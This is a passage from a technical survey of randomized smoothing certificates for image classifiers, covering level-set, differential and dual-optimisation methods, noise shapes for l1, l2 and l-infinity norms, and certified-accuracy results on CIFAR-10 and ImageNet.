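To settle it, write s_i = a_i². The l2 size of the shift fixes the sum of the s_i, and the logarithm of the overlap is the sum of the terms log(1 − √s_i). The function log(1 − √s) is convex as long as √s is at most 1/2. At the edge of the certified region the overlap equals 3/2 − p_A, which is at least 1/2 whatever p_A is. No single factor can be smaller than the whole product, so every a_i is at most 1/2 and all the terms lie in the convex range. By Jensen's inequality, their sum is then lowest, for a given l2 size, when all the s_i are equal. So the worst direction is the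 diagonal, where each coordinate moves by ‖v‖₂/√d, and

$$R_2 = 2b\sqrt d\left(1 - \big(\tfrac32 - p_A\big)^{1/d}\right) = 55.43 \times 0.00038 = 0.021.$$

Testing only shifts along an axis would give an l2 radius of 0.849, about forty times too large. A diagonal shift of that l2 size changes each colour value by 0.015, or about 4 levels out of 255, but the original and shifted cubes share only about a trillionth of their volume. The worst base classifier therefore changes its answer on practically every noisy copy.

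For p of 2 and above, the diagonal remains the worst direction by the same convexity argument, using s_i = a_i^p. For p below 1, the axis is the worst, since the lp size is never smaller than the l1 size and equals it on the axes. For p between 1 and 2, the convexity holds only while every a_i is at most 1 − 1/p, and a shift at the edge of the region can have a coordinate above that limit. In this example, the diagonal is still the worst for p above about 1.21, because any shift with a coordinate beyond the limit is longer than the diagonal one. At p = 1.04 the diagonal is no longer the worst, because it reaches the edge at an lp size of 0.856 and the axis reaches it at 0.849. A certificate for every lp norm therefore takes several arguments even for this very simple noise, and values of p just above 1 need a further one.

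The pattern follows from the shape of the certified region. Since the overlap lies between 1 − Σa_i and exp(−Σa_i), every shift with l1 size below 0.849 is safe and no shift with l1 size above 1.166 is. The region is therefore close to an l1 ball, and only a very small l2 ball and an even smaller cube fit inside an l1 ball.

### Comparison with round noise

Uniform noise on a ball makes a useful third case because it has no tails either, and only its shape differs from the cube's. Two overlapping balls share two equal caps, and since the noise is round, no direction needs checking. With the same σ, p_A and d, the radii are:

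| Norm | Gaussian | Uniform on a ball | Uniform on a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1.163 | 0.659 | 0.849 |
| l2 | 1.163 | 0.659 | 0.021 |
| l-infinity | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.00038 |

The two entries of 0.021 are nearly equal by coincidence. Replacing the ball with the cube raises the l1 radius by 29% and divides the l2 and l-infinity radii by about 31. The cube's l2 and l-infinity radii are about 55 times smaller than those for Gaussian noise. This factor grows with √d, so it would be about 390 for an ImageNet image.

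Gaussian noise also gives the larger l1 radius in this example, even though uniform noise has a reputation for large l1 radii, because the order depends on p_A. The cube's l1 radius, 3.46σ(p_A − 1/2), is larger than the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), until p_A reaches about 0.933. Above that, the Gaussian radius keeps growing, while the cube's can never exceed b, which is 0.866 here. Comparing radii at equal p_A also ignores that a network may recognise images better under one noise than under another, which has to be tested experimentally.

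### How much of the work is case by case

Hong and colleagues describe the derivation of radii for different norms in this and related work as "subject to case-by-case theoretical analyses", and propose a numerical search instead. For example, the cube's l1, l2 and l-infinity radii all come from one short formula for the overlap, but each needed its own proof of the worst direction. Noise with an irregular shape would be harder still to analyze, because even the overlap would have no formula.

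The description is less fair for round noise, where a new distribution needs no new proof as long as ψ is smooth and decreasing. It requires only ψ, its inverse and the distribution of r. The table is then computed from the same two averages, and the conversion formula extends the result to every norm.

Hong and colleagues' comparison of methods overstates the work of Yang and colleagues by listing it as strictly tight for any lp norm with p above 0. The level-set method is exact for the cases it can handle, but many of the published radii come from the differential method, which in general guarantees only a lower bound. For noise that is not round, the published radii cover only l1 and sometimes l-infinity. Hong and colleagues themselves report that the l1 radius for Pareto noise falls below their numerical estimate, and conclude that it is not tight.

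Users of rs4a, the code that Yang and colleagues released, don't see most of this analysis. They pick a noise from the library, set the dimension and σ, and pass the lower bound on p_A to a certification function along with the norm. The example in the documentation uses uniform noise on a cube with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, certified in l1, so a bound of 0.99 should return the 0.849 derived above. The library stores precomputed tables of radii and includes unit tests for the noises, though some tests use random draws and occasionally fail by chance. It automates the sampling, the confidence bound and the conversion to a radius for the combinations of noise and norm that its developers worked out. For any other combination, someone still has to find the overlap and prove which direction is the worst before writing the code.

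## The differential method and the choice of noise shape for each norm

The level-set method works best for round noise because most other shapes lack a simple formula for the overlap, an obvious worst direction, or both. Yang and colleagues avoid these problems with a second technique, the differential method, which is somewhat less exact. It considers only infinitesimal shifts, for which the worst direction in the l1 and l-infinity norms is easy to find, and adds up the resulting vote losses to get a radius. The same calculation also helps in choosing the noise, because it shows which noise gives the slowest loss of votes in a given norm.

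### How fast the losing labels can gain votes

Let p be the share of votes that go to labels other than the winner. At x this share is 1 − p_A, and the prediction can't change until it reaches 1/2. The highest rate at which p can grow as the input starts to move is

$$\Phi_q(p) = \sup_{\|v\|=1}\ \sup_{U:\,q(U)=p}\ \lim_{r\to 0^+}\frac{q(U-rv)-p}{r}.$$

Here U is the set of noise values for which the base classifier returns a losing label, q(U) is the probability of that set, and U − rv is the same set seen from the shifted input. The outer maximum runs over all directions, with size measured in the chosen norm, and the inner one over all base classifiers with losing share p. (The subscript q distinguishes this rate from the normal distribution function Φ.)

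A limit on the rate gives a minimum distance. Suppose the input moves away from x in a straight line. While the losing share is p, each unit of distance adds at most Φ_q(p) to it, so raising the share by dp takes a distance of at least dp/Φ_q(p). Raising it from 1 − p_A to 1/2 takes at least

$$R = \int_{1-p_A}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{\Phi_q(p)},$$

and every perturbation shorter than R is harmless, whatever its direction.

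We can compute Φ_q by writing the noise density as a constant times exp(−ψ(z)). For a tiny shift rv, the likelihood ratio at z is about 1 + r v·∇ψ(z), and we call v·∇ψ(z) the slope at z. The Neyman-Pearson argument applies again with slopes in place of ratios, so the losing region that grows fastest consists of the points with the largest slopes, taken in decreasing order until their probability adds up to p. Φ_q(p) is the sum of their slopes, weighted by probability.

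For a fixed region U, the growth rate is linear in v, so it reaches its maximum over a norm ball at a corner, which gives the worst direction. The corners of the l1 ball lie on the axes, and those of the l-infinity ball lie on the long diagonals. If swapping coordinates or changing their signs leaves the noise distribution unchanged, all the corners of a ball are equivalent, and checking one is enough.

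The lp ball has no corners when p is strictly between 1 and infinity, so one still has to compare all directions unless the noise is rotationally symmetric. This is why the published radii for other noises cover only l1 and l-infinity. An l1 radius also holds for every p below 1.

### An example with cubic level sets

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with noise whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), certified against l1 perturbations. The level sets are cubes, and the density depends only on the coordinate that is largest in absolute value. For a shift along the first axis, the slope is therefore

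- 1/λ where the first coordinate is the largest and positive, which has probability 1/(2d);
- −1/λ where it is the largest and negative, which also has probability 1/(2d);
- 0 everywhere else.

The fastest-growing region takes all the points with slope 1/λ and fills up the rest of its probability with points of slope 0, which contribute nothing. So Φ_q(p) = 1/(2dλ) for every p between 1/(2d) and 1/2, and the integral gives

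$$R_1 = 2d\lambda\,(p_A - \tfrac12) \qquad \text{for } p_A \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2d}.$$

For larger p_A, the losing region starts out smaller than the region of slope 1/λ, so Φ_q(p) = p/λ until p reaches 1/(2d), and the radius is λ log(1/(2d(1 − p_A))) + λ(d − 1).

Despite the factor d, the radius hardly changes with the size of the image, because λ has to shrink to keep the variance fixed. For a standard deviation of σ per coordinate, λ = σ√3/√((d + 1)(d + 2)), so 2dλ is about 3.46σ, the same multiple as for uniform noise on a cube. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and d = 3,072, as in the earlier examples, the l1 radius is 0.848, compared with 0.849 for the uniform cube.

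The exponential and uniform noises have nearly the same radii because, in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of each lies close to the surface of a cube with half-width 0.866. Yang and colleagues find throughout their comparisons that noises concentrated around the same level set have nearly the same radii. The exponential noise has a tail, so its radius has no upper limit as p_A approaches 1, but in practice the tail makes no difference. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, its l1 radius is 0.8656, still slightly smaller than the uniform noise's 0.8659.

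Against l-infinity perturbations, one shifts along a diagonal. The slope is then 1/λ on half of the noise and −1/λ on the other half, which gives Φ_q(p) = p/λ and

$$R_\infty = \lambda \log\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)} = 0.0011.$$

This is almost three times the uniform cube's l-infinity radius, although the l1 radii are the same. It is still less than a third of one colour level.

### Independent noise against l1 perturbations

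The method gives a particularly simple answer when the noise in each coordinate is independent, symmetric and log-concave. Log-concave means that the density is a constant times exp(−φ(t)) with φ convex. If F is the distribution function of one coordinate, the l1 radius is

$$R_1 = F^{-1}(p_A).$$

When the input shifts along the first axis, the slope at z is φ′(z₁). This increases with z₁ because φ is convex, so the fastest-growing losing region is a half-space z₁ > s. As the input moves, the half-space's boundary gets closer to the centre of the noise, and the region gains probability at a rate equal to the density of one coordinate at the boundary. The integral of 1/Φ_q is then the distance the boundary travels from F⁻¹(p_A) to the centre, where the label loses its majority.

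The same half-space remains the fastest-growing region all the way, so a single base classifier attains the bound and the radius is tight. Three familiar noises fit the formula:

| Noise in each coordinate | l1 radius | At standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) |
| Laplace, scale λ | λ log(1/(2(1 − p_A))) | 0.707σ log(1/(2(1 − p_A))) |
| uniform on [−b, b] | 2b(p_A − 1/2) | 3.46σ(p_A − 1/2) |

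Cohen and colleagues had derived these radii for Gaussian noise, Teng and colleagues for Laplace noise, and Lee and colleagues for uniform noise. The uniform density jumps at its edges and so is not differentiable there, but Yang and colleagues extend the method to such jumps by also counting the volume that the noise newly covers as it shifts.

### When the radius is only a lower bound

The differential method adds up the worst losses at each instant, and these losses may belong to different base classifiers. The real base classifier stays fixed as the input moves, so the method certifies less than the exact radius when the fastest-growing region changes along the way.

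The differential method can underestimate the radius for Pareto noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to (1 + |t|/λ)^(−a−1), with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The density falls most steeply just to the right of the peak, so the fastest-growing losing region is initially a band 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ c. Once the input has moved, part of that band lies on the wrong side of the new centre, and a different band would grow faster. In one dimension with a = 3, λ = 1 and p_A = 0.873, the method's integral gives a radius of 0.39, while the exact Neyman-Pearson calculation gives 0.50. Yang and colleagues accordingly claim tightness for log-concave noise but not for Pareto noise.

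For round noise the loss is much smaller. In the three-dimensional example from the level-set method, the density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂) and p_A = 0.9. The slope is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so Φ_q(p) = p(1 − p) and the differential radius is log(p_A/(1 − p_A)) = log 9 ≈ 2.20, compared with an exact radius of about 2.27. When Yang and colleagues plotted both radii for this family, the differential radius was very slightly low in 2 and 4 dimensions and indistinguishable from the exact one in 32 and 1,024.

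For uniform noise on a cube against l-infinity perturbations, however, the differential method gives only the approximation 2b(p_A − 1/2)/d from the level-set example. At p_A = 0.99, this stays about 27% below the exact radius even as d grows.

In return for this loss, the method covers pairs of noise and norm that had no certificate before. Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) had proposed a general framework that replaces the shifted noises with a larger set of distributions, all within a certain statistical distance of the original noise. Yang and colleagues report that this framework's radii are too loose in practice except for Gaussian noise, and that it could certify only the same lp norm the noise was built on. The differential method gives, for example, an l-infinity radius for Laplace noise. Along a diagonal, the slope is 1/λ times a sum of d random signs, which is nearly Gaussian for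 large d, so the radius is about λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. This is 1/√2 times the radius for Gaussian noise of equal variance.

### The best shape for each norm

The radius is the integral of 1/Φ_q, so noise with a smaller Φ_q gives a larger radius. For example, when the noise is uniform on a set S of volume 1, a small shift moves part of S outside its original boundary, and in the worst case the whole newly covered region has losing labels. If S is convex, the volume of that region is the length of the shift times the area of S's projection along the shift direction. The best S therefore has the smallest maximum projection area, with each direction weighted by its length in the chosen norm.

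A cube does well against l1 perturbations because it shows only one face when seen along an axis, but it shows many faces when seen along a diagonal. The following table gives the growth rate in the worst direction for three shapes of volume 1, using large-d values where the rate depends on d in a complicated way. Yang and colleagues calculate the l1 and l-infinity columns, and the l2 column follows from the same surface formula.

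| Shape | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube | 1 | √d | d |
| l2 ball | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65√d |
| l1 ball | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.17√d |

The best possible shape is a Wulff crystal, named after the physicist George Wulff, who in 1901 described the shape a crystal takes to minimise its surface energy. When the norm ball has finitely many corners, the crystal is a zonotope, formed by drawing a segment from the origin to each corner and taking all sums of one point from each segment. The corners of the l1 ball lie on perpendicular axes, so the crystal for l1 is a cube. For l2 it is a ball. For l-infinity it is a square rotated by 45 degrees in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, which has twelve diamond-shaped faces, in three. In higher dimensions, the l-infinity crystal has no simpler description than the sum of segments.

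The proof uses the fact that the growth rate at the worst corner is at least the average over all corners. That average is a kind of surface energy, in which the energy of each patch of the surface of S depends on the direction it faces. A known theorem about crystals identifies the shape with the lowest total energy for a given volume. If the symmetries of the norm ball can carry any corner to any other, this shape has the same growth rate at every corner. Its maximum then equals its average, so no other shape of the same volume has a smaller maximum.

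Yang and colleagues extend the result from uniform noise to symmetric densities that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. Among all such densities whose superlevel sets have the same volumes, the one with crystal-shaped level sets has the smallest Φ_q(1/2). A related theorem suggests that the profile of the density matters little once its level sets have the right shape. For a given spread, Φ_q(1/2) has a lower bound, and for the l2 norm, Gaussian noise comes within about 0.02% of that bound at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

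The l-infinity crystal is of little direct use because it is a very complicated polytope and hard to sample from. Yang and colleagues argue that a sphere does equally well in the limit of high dimension. Part of their calculation is heuristic, since it treats random sign vectors as Gaussian, and they call the result a claim instead of a theorem, though they checked the approximations numerically. The table also shows that the cube does much worse here than the ball, since its rate grows with d while the ball's grows with √d.

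### How far the l1 advantage extends

The optimality theorem concerns only p = 1/2. For an input with p_A = 1/2 + ε, the radius is about ε/Φ_q(1/2), so the theorem identifies the best shape for inputs that the smoothed classifier only just decides. It also compares noises with equal volumes, whereas experimenters usually compare noises with equal variance. For l1, the closed-form radii show what happens at equal variance and larger p_A. With σ = 1 they are:

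| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Near p_A = 1/2, the uniform radius is 38% larger than the Gaussian radius and about two and a half times the Laplace radius. The uniform and Gaussian radii cross at a p_A of about 0.933, where both are 1.50. Above about 0.954, for the inputs that a classifier recognises most reliably, the ranking is reversed, with Laplace noise giving the largest radius and uniform noise the smallest.

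Uniform noise can still be a reasonable choice, because one can reach a large radius by increasing σ and accepting a lower p_A. Certifying an l1 radius of 4.0 requires a p_A of at least 0.83 with uniform noise at σ = 3.5, compared with 0.989 for Laplace noise at σ = 1.5. Experiments are needed to determine which combination certifies more images.

### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding the noise to the training images. They trained a separate network for each type of noise and each of several values of σ, and certified with 100,000 noisy copies per image and an error rate of 0.001. For each radius, they report the best certified accuracy among all the values of σ, so the entries in a row of the table below may come from different networks.

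| Certified accuracy (%) at l1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

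Stability training adds a penalty when the network's predictions on clean and noisy copies of an image differ. The Laplace results did not use stability training, so the fair comparison is with uniform noise without it. On CIFAR-10, pre-training on small ImageNet images raised the result further, to 74% at radius 0.5 and 33% at radius 4.0.

Even this comparison may slightly favour uniform noise at the largest radii. The paper lists values of σ from 0.15 to 1.5 for all noises, and further values up to 3.5 for noise with cubic level sets. The Gaussian and Laplace networks that Yang and colleagues released stop at σ = 1.25. Uniform noise needed the wider range because its l1 radius can never exceed 1.73σ, but the Laplace baseline might also have improved with larger σ. The wider range does not explain the large gap at radius 0.5.

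The other cubic noises matched uniform noise after some tuning but did not beat it. Noises with other level sets, including Pareto noise, did worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that the shape of the level sets matters more than the tails.

Yang and colleagues attribute much more of the improvement to easier training under uniform noise than to larger radii at a given p_A. To separate the two causes, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a plain fully connected network, which was equally accurate on clean images under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise of the same σ. Uniform noise still gave higher certified accuracy with this network, but by a smaller margin. With AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and even more with the Wide ResNet, training under uniform noise gave clearly higher accuracy.

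They then tried to find out why training was easier. When they rotated the noise by a fixed rotation of the 3,072-dimensional space and left the images alone, the difference between the noises disappeared. When they rotated the images instead, it became smaller but remained. The first result is probably due to a typical rotation turning each coordinate of the noise into a mixture of thousands of independent values. This mixture is nearly Gaussian whatever the original noise was, so the network is trained on almost the same noise in each case.

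For l2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the best of the tested exponential and power-law noises with spherical level sets only matched Gaussian noise. For l-infinity, noises with spherical level sets certified more images than those with level sets shaped like a cube or the l1 ball, as the theory predicts.

### l1 certification since 2020

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) introduces splitting noise, which hides exact colour values instead of adding random numbers to them. Levine and Feizi later used similar random bins for p below 1. When λ is at least 0.5, each coordinate x_i gets one cut s_i, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ. Smaller values of λ require more than one cut. A cut between 0 and 1 splits the range of colour values in two, and the base classifier receives only the midpoint of the part that contains x_i. With s_i = 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes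 0.25. If the cut falls above 1, every value becomes 0.5, and the coordinate carries no information.

As with those bins, the share of votes lost can't exceed the chance that a cut separates x from x + v in some coordinate. That chance is at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ), so the prediction can't change as long as ‖v‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − 1/2). Uniform noise on [−λ, λ] gives the same radius.

The argument now holds even if the cuts in different coordinates depend on one another. One can therefore tie all the cuts together so that only a few patterns are possible, and compute p_A exactly, as in the scheme for p below 1. Additive uniform noise doesn't allow this. If all coordinates received the same random number, for example, the differences between them would remain visible, and changing a single coordinate could change every noisy copy.

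*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the largest recent figures, in a comparison on CIFAR-10 where the strongest baseline is still the uniform noise of 2020. Uniform noise certifies 69.8% of images at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0, close to the original results. The paper reports 84.3% and 76.1% for its new method, which uses Laplace noise. Earlier certificates with Laplace noise reach only about 7% at radius 3.0.

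These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The l1 radius for Laplace noise is already tight for a given p_A, so the improvement must come from higher values of p_A or from additional information about the base classifier. The method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network and fits a probability distribution to the result, rather than relying on vote counts alone. A confidence bound from vote counts is valid for any network, but probabilities from an approximation are only as reliable as the approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* describes its certification as statistically sound, but anyone treating 76.1% as a new record should first check that its proof accounts for the approximation error.

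### One noise for every norm

The best noise shape depends on the norm, but the wrong shape reduces the certified radius much more in some norms than in others. For inputs with p_A near 1/2, using a ball instead of a cube shrinks the l1 radius by a constant factor, 1.65 at equal volume or 1.38 at equal variance. The l2 and l-infinity radii shrink by a factor that grows with √d if a cube is used instead of a ball. A single noise distribution for every norm should therefore be round, and the experiments give no reason to prefer another round noise to the Gaussian.

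Laplace noise is the most plausible alternative, since it has the larger l1 radius when p_A is high. Yang and colleagues list no l2 radius for it, but the differential method can supply one. For a shift of l2 size 1, the slope has mean 0 and variance 1/λ² in every direction. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no region of probability p can then grow faster than √(p(1 − p))/λ, which gives

$$R_2 \ge \lambda\left(\frac{\pi}{2} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{1-p_A}\right).$$

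With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this guarantees an l2 radius of 0.484. The true l2 radius can't be much above 0.82, because a diagonal shift of about that size could change the label. The l1 radius is 1.383 and the l-infinity radius is about 0.015. Compared with Gaussian noise, Laplace noise gives a radius that is 19% larger in l1, at least 29% smaller in l2, and about 29% smaller in l-infinity.

The Gaussian's disadvantage in l1 is larger in practice than the difference in radii alone, because networks also learn better under uniform noise. Yang and colleagues tested networks on noises other than the one used in training, at σ = 0.5, and accuracy on clean images was always highest when the two matched. Getting the l1 results of uniform noise and the l2 results of Gaussian noise therefore usually requires training and certifying two networks, instead of certifying one network with both noises,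 and the two networks may give the same image different labels.

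## Black-box certification by dual optimisation

The level-set and differential methods both depend on the geometry of the noise. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the Neyman-Pearson bound W numerically, replacing the search over base classifiers with a search over one number. Their method needs only samples of the noise and a formula for its density, so it can handle densities whose level sets have no convenient shape, but it still requires a proof of which shift is worst.

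### One number in place of all classifiers

W is a minimum over all functions h with values between 0 and 1 that match the observed p_A. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, had already posed the problem in this form. Zhang and colleagues solve it with a Lagrange multiplier. They drop the requirement that h match p_A and add a term that charges a price λ for any shortfall:

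$$L(h,\lambda) = \int h(z)\,q(z-v)\,dz + \lambda\Big(p_A - \int h(z)\,q(z)\,dz\Big).$$

If h meets the requirement, the extra term is zero, so the minimum of L over all h can't be larger than W. This minimum is easy to find because each point z now contributes separately. The best h is 1 wherever the likelihood ratio is below λ and 0 elsewhere, which gives

$$W(p_A,v) \ \ge\ \lambda p_A - D_\lambda(v), \qquad D_\lambda(v) = \int \max\big(0,\ \lambda q(z) - q(z-v)\big)\,dz.$$

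The discrepancy D is the amount by which λ times the noise density exceeds the shifted noise density, integrated over the points where it is larger. At λ = 1, D is the total variation distance between the original and shifted noise distributions.

In the four-region example from the first section, with p_A = 0.8 and λ = 1, the discrepancy is (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the bound is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Raising λ to 1.5 gives 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, which is the exact worst case found earlier, and at λ = 2 the bound falls back to 0.4. The best λ is the cut-off likelihood ratio, here 1.5. At that value, the function that minimises L is the worst classifier (up to ties), which meets the requirement with no penalty. For a single shift, the best λ therefore always gives W exactly.

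To certify a whole ball of shifts, one takes the largest discrepancy in the ball:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda p_A - \max_{\|v\|_p\le r} D_\lambda(v)\Big\}.$$

If this bound is above 1/2, the radius r is safe. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when the same shift has the largest discrepancy for every λ. If the worst shift depends on λ, the bound could be lower than the true minimum, but it would still be valid.

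Every λ gives a valid bound, so a poor choice of λ can only make the certificate smaller. But as with the other methods, missing the worst shift can make the certificate false.

### The Laplace and Gaussian radii again

For Laplace noise of scale b and the l1 norm, the worst shift changes one coordinate by r. The likelihood ratio is then never larger than e^(r/b), and it equals that maximum on a share ½e^(−r/b) of the noise. Setting λ = e^(r/b) makes the discrepancy simply λ − 1, so the bound is

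$$1 - e^{r/b}(1 - p_A).$$

The bound is above 1/2 exactly when r < b log(1/(2(1 − p_A))), the radius that Teng and colleagues had derived. This λ is the best choice as long as 1 − p_A ≤ ½e^(−r/b). For larger r another λ is better, but the bound is still below 1/2.

For Gaussian noise and a shift of l2 size s, the discrepancy is

$$D_\lambda = \lambda\,\Phi\Big(\frac{s}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma\ln\lambda}{s}\Big) - \Phi\Big(-\frac{s}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma\ln\lambda}{s}\Big),$$

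and setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \exp\Big(\frac{s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sigma} - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

At this λ, the first Φ equals p_A, so the two terms multiplied by λ cancel. This leaves Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and a shift of length 1, the best λ is about 14.2 and the bound is 0.628. The shift is therefore safe, which agrees with the exact radius of 1.163.

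### Estimating the discrepancy by sampling

Most other noises have no such formula. The discrepancy is also an average over the noise, however,

$$D_\lambda(v) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,\max\Big(0,\ \lambda - \frac{q(z-v)}{q(z)}\Big),$$

so one can draw samples of the noise, compute the likelihood ratio at each and take the mean. The practical algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has these steps:

1. Choose the radius r to test and set v to the shift of that size that a theorem identifies as the worst.
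2. Use small batches of samples to estimate p_A and the discrepancy, and pick the λ on a grid that gives the largest bound.
3. With that λ fixed, draw fresh samples and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A and a new estimate of the discrepancy.
4. Subtract the possible sampling error and certify r if the result is at least 1/2.

The fresh samples serve the same purpose as the second batch in CERTIFY. Two estimates can now fail, so if each has an error rate of 0.001, the combined error rate can be as high as 0.002.

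Each sampled value lies between 0 and λ. With n samples, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits the error of their mean to

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

except with probability α. At α = 0.001 this is 0.0062λ for 100,000 samples and 0.062λ for 1,000. In the Gaussian example, with λ = 14.2, the error can reach 0.09 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. The table shows the exact bound for several values of λ and what is left after subtracting the error.

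| λ | Exact bound | Less error, 100,000 samples | Less error, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.246 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.242 |
| 9.8 | 0.616 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| 14.2 | 0.628 | 0.540 | −0.247 |
| 50 | 0.408 | 0.100 | −2.67 |

100,000 samples are still enough to certify the shift, and the best λ falls to about 9.8 because a smaller λ gives a smaller error. With 1,000 samples, no λ raises the bound above 0.30.

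Since the error is proportional to λ, subtracting it has the same effect as lowering p_A, by 0.0062 with 100,000 samples or 0.062 with 1,000. The largest certifiable radius in the example falls from 1.163 to about 1.07 with 100,000 samples and to 0.73 with 1,000. The radius shrinks most when p_A is close to 1. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the closed formula gives a radius of 3.8σ, while the sampled bound can't be much larger than 2.5σ.

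Most of this loss is avoidable. The discrepancy depends on the noise, λ and v but not on the image or the network, so one could estimate it once with many millions of samples and reuse it for every image. The published algorithm instead draws new samples for each image. Sampling also takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the network. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wider confidence interval than necessary. At λ = 14.2, the standard error of the mean is about 0.006 with 100,000 samples, so an interval that used the observed variance would be roughly three times narrower.

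### Proving which shift is the worst

Zhang and colleagues prove which shift is worst for three families of noise, one for each norm they consider. Each density is built from norms of the noise vector and has a parameter k ≥ 0.

| Norm | Noise density, up to a constant | Worst shift of size r |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | ‖z‖₁^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₁/b) | (r, 0, …, 0) |
| l2 | ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/2σ²) | (r, 0, …, 0) |
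| l-infinity | ‖z‖_∞^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/2σ²) | (r, r, …, r) |

The central step is to show that the discrepancy never falls when a coordinate of the shift grows. By symmetry, we can assume that every coordinate of v is positive or zero. Let H be the set of points where λq(z) is at least q(z − v), since only these points contribute to the discrepancy. If v₁ increases slightly, the density of the shifted noise rises at points with z₁ > v₁, so their contribution falls. Where z₁ < v₁, the density falls and the contribution rises.

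To compare the two effects, we pair each point of H that has z₁ > v₁ with its mirror image, obtained by replacing z₁ with 2v₁ − z₁. Both points are equally far from v in every norm, so the shifted density is the same at both and changes at opposite rates. The mirror image is also at least as close to the centre of the unshifted noise, so q is at least as large there. The mirror image therefore also belongs to H. Every fall in the discrepancy has a matching rise, and any unpaired points of H can only add to the discrepancy.

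For l-infinity, this makes the corner where every coordinate of v equals r the worst shift, because all the coordinates can grow to r at once. For l2, the noise is rotationally symmetric, so only the length of the shift matters. The l-infinity argument requires only that the noise density is symmetric and falls as any coordinate grows in magnitude. The corner is therefore also the worst l-infinity shift for many other noises, including Laplace noise, and the dual bound can give their l-infinity radii.

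The l1 case needs a further step, because a shift of fixed l1 size can be concentrated in one coordinate or spread over several. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem for this, but they print its inequality the wrong way round, and the reflection they suggest for the proof doesn't always bring a point closer to the centre. The result is still correct, as the following argument shows. Suppose the first two coordinates of the shift v are a and c, with a ≤ c, and move a little of the size from c to a. The discrepancy then falls at points with z₁ > a and z₂ < c, and rises at points with z₁ < a and z₂ > c. Take a point of H where it rises and swap its first two displacements from v, so that (a + s, c + t) becomes (a + t, c + s). Its l1 distance from v stays the same and its l1 distance from zero doesn't increase, so the new point is also in H, and the discrepancy falls there as fast as it rises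 at the original point. Evening out the coordinates therefore never increases the discrepancy, and the worst l1 shift puts everything into one coordinate.

These theorems cover an lp norm strictly between l1 and l-infinity only when the noise is round, in which case the conversion formula gives a radius in every other norm. The l-infinity family isn't round when k is above 0, so its certificates imply little about other norms. An l-infinity radius of R implies an l2 radius of R but nothing larger.

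### Noise weighted towards the centre

Zhang and colleagues treat the two terms of the dual bound as a trade-off. The first term, λp_A, is large when the base classifier recognises the noisy images. The second, the discrepancy, is small when shifting the noise makes little difference. They look for noise that keeps the first term large and the discrepancy small.

They object to Gaussian noise because in high dimensions almost none of it is near the image. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the length of the noise vector is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. The noise lies in a thin shell because the volume available at distance r from the centre grows as r^(d−1), which outweighs the higher density near the centre. Lowering σ brings the shell inwards but also makes it thinner, so a shift does more damage. The factor ‖z‖₂^(−k) instead reduces the power of r from d − 1 to d −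 1 − k, which brings the shell inwards and leaves its thickness nearly unchanged.

For their experiments, they took networks that other researchers had trained with Gaussian or Laplace noise and changed only the noise used for certification. They report higher certified accuracy at every radius tested:

| Certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
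| l1, Laplace noise | 49 | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| l1, centre-weighted noise | 51 | 34 | 22 | 17 |
| l2, Gaussian noise | 43 | 23 | 14 | 10 |
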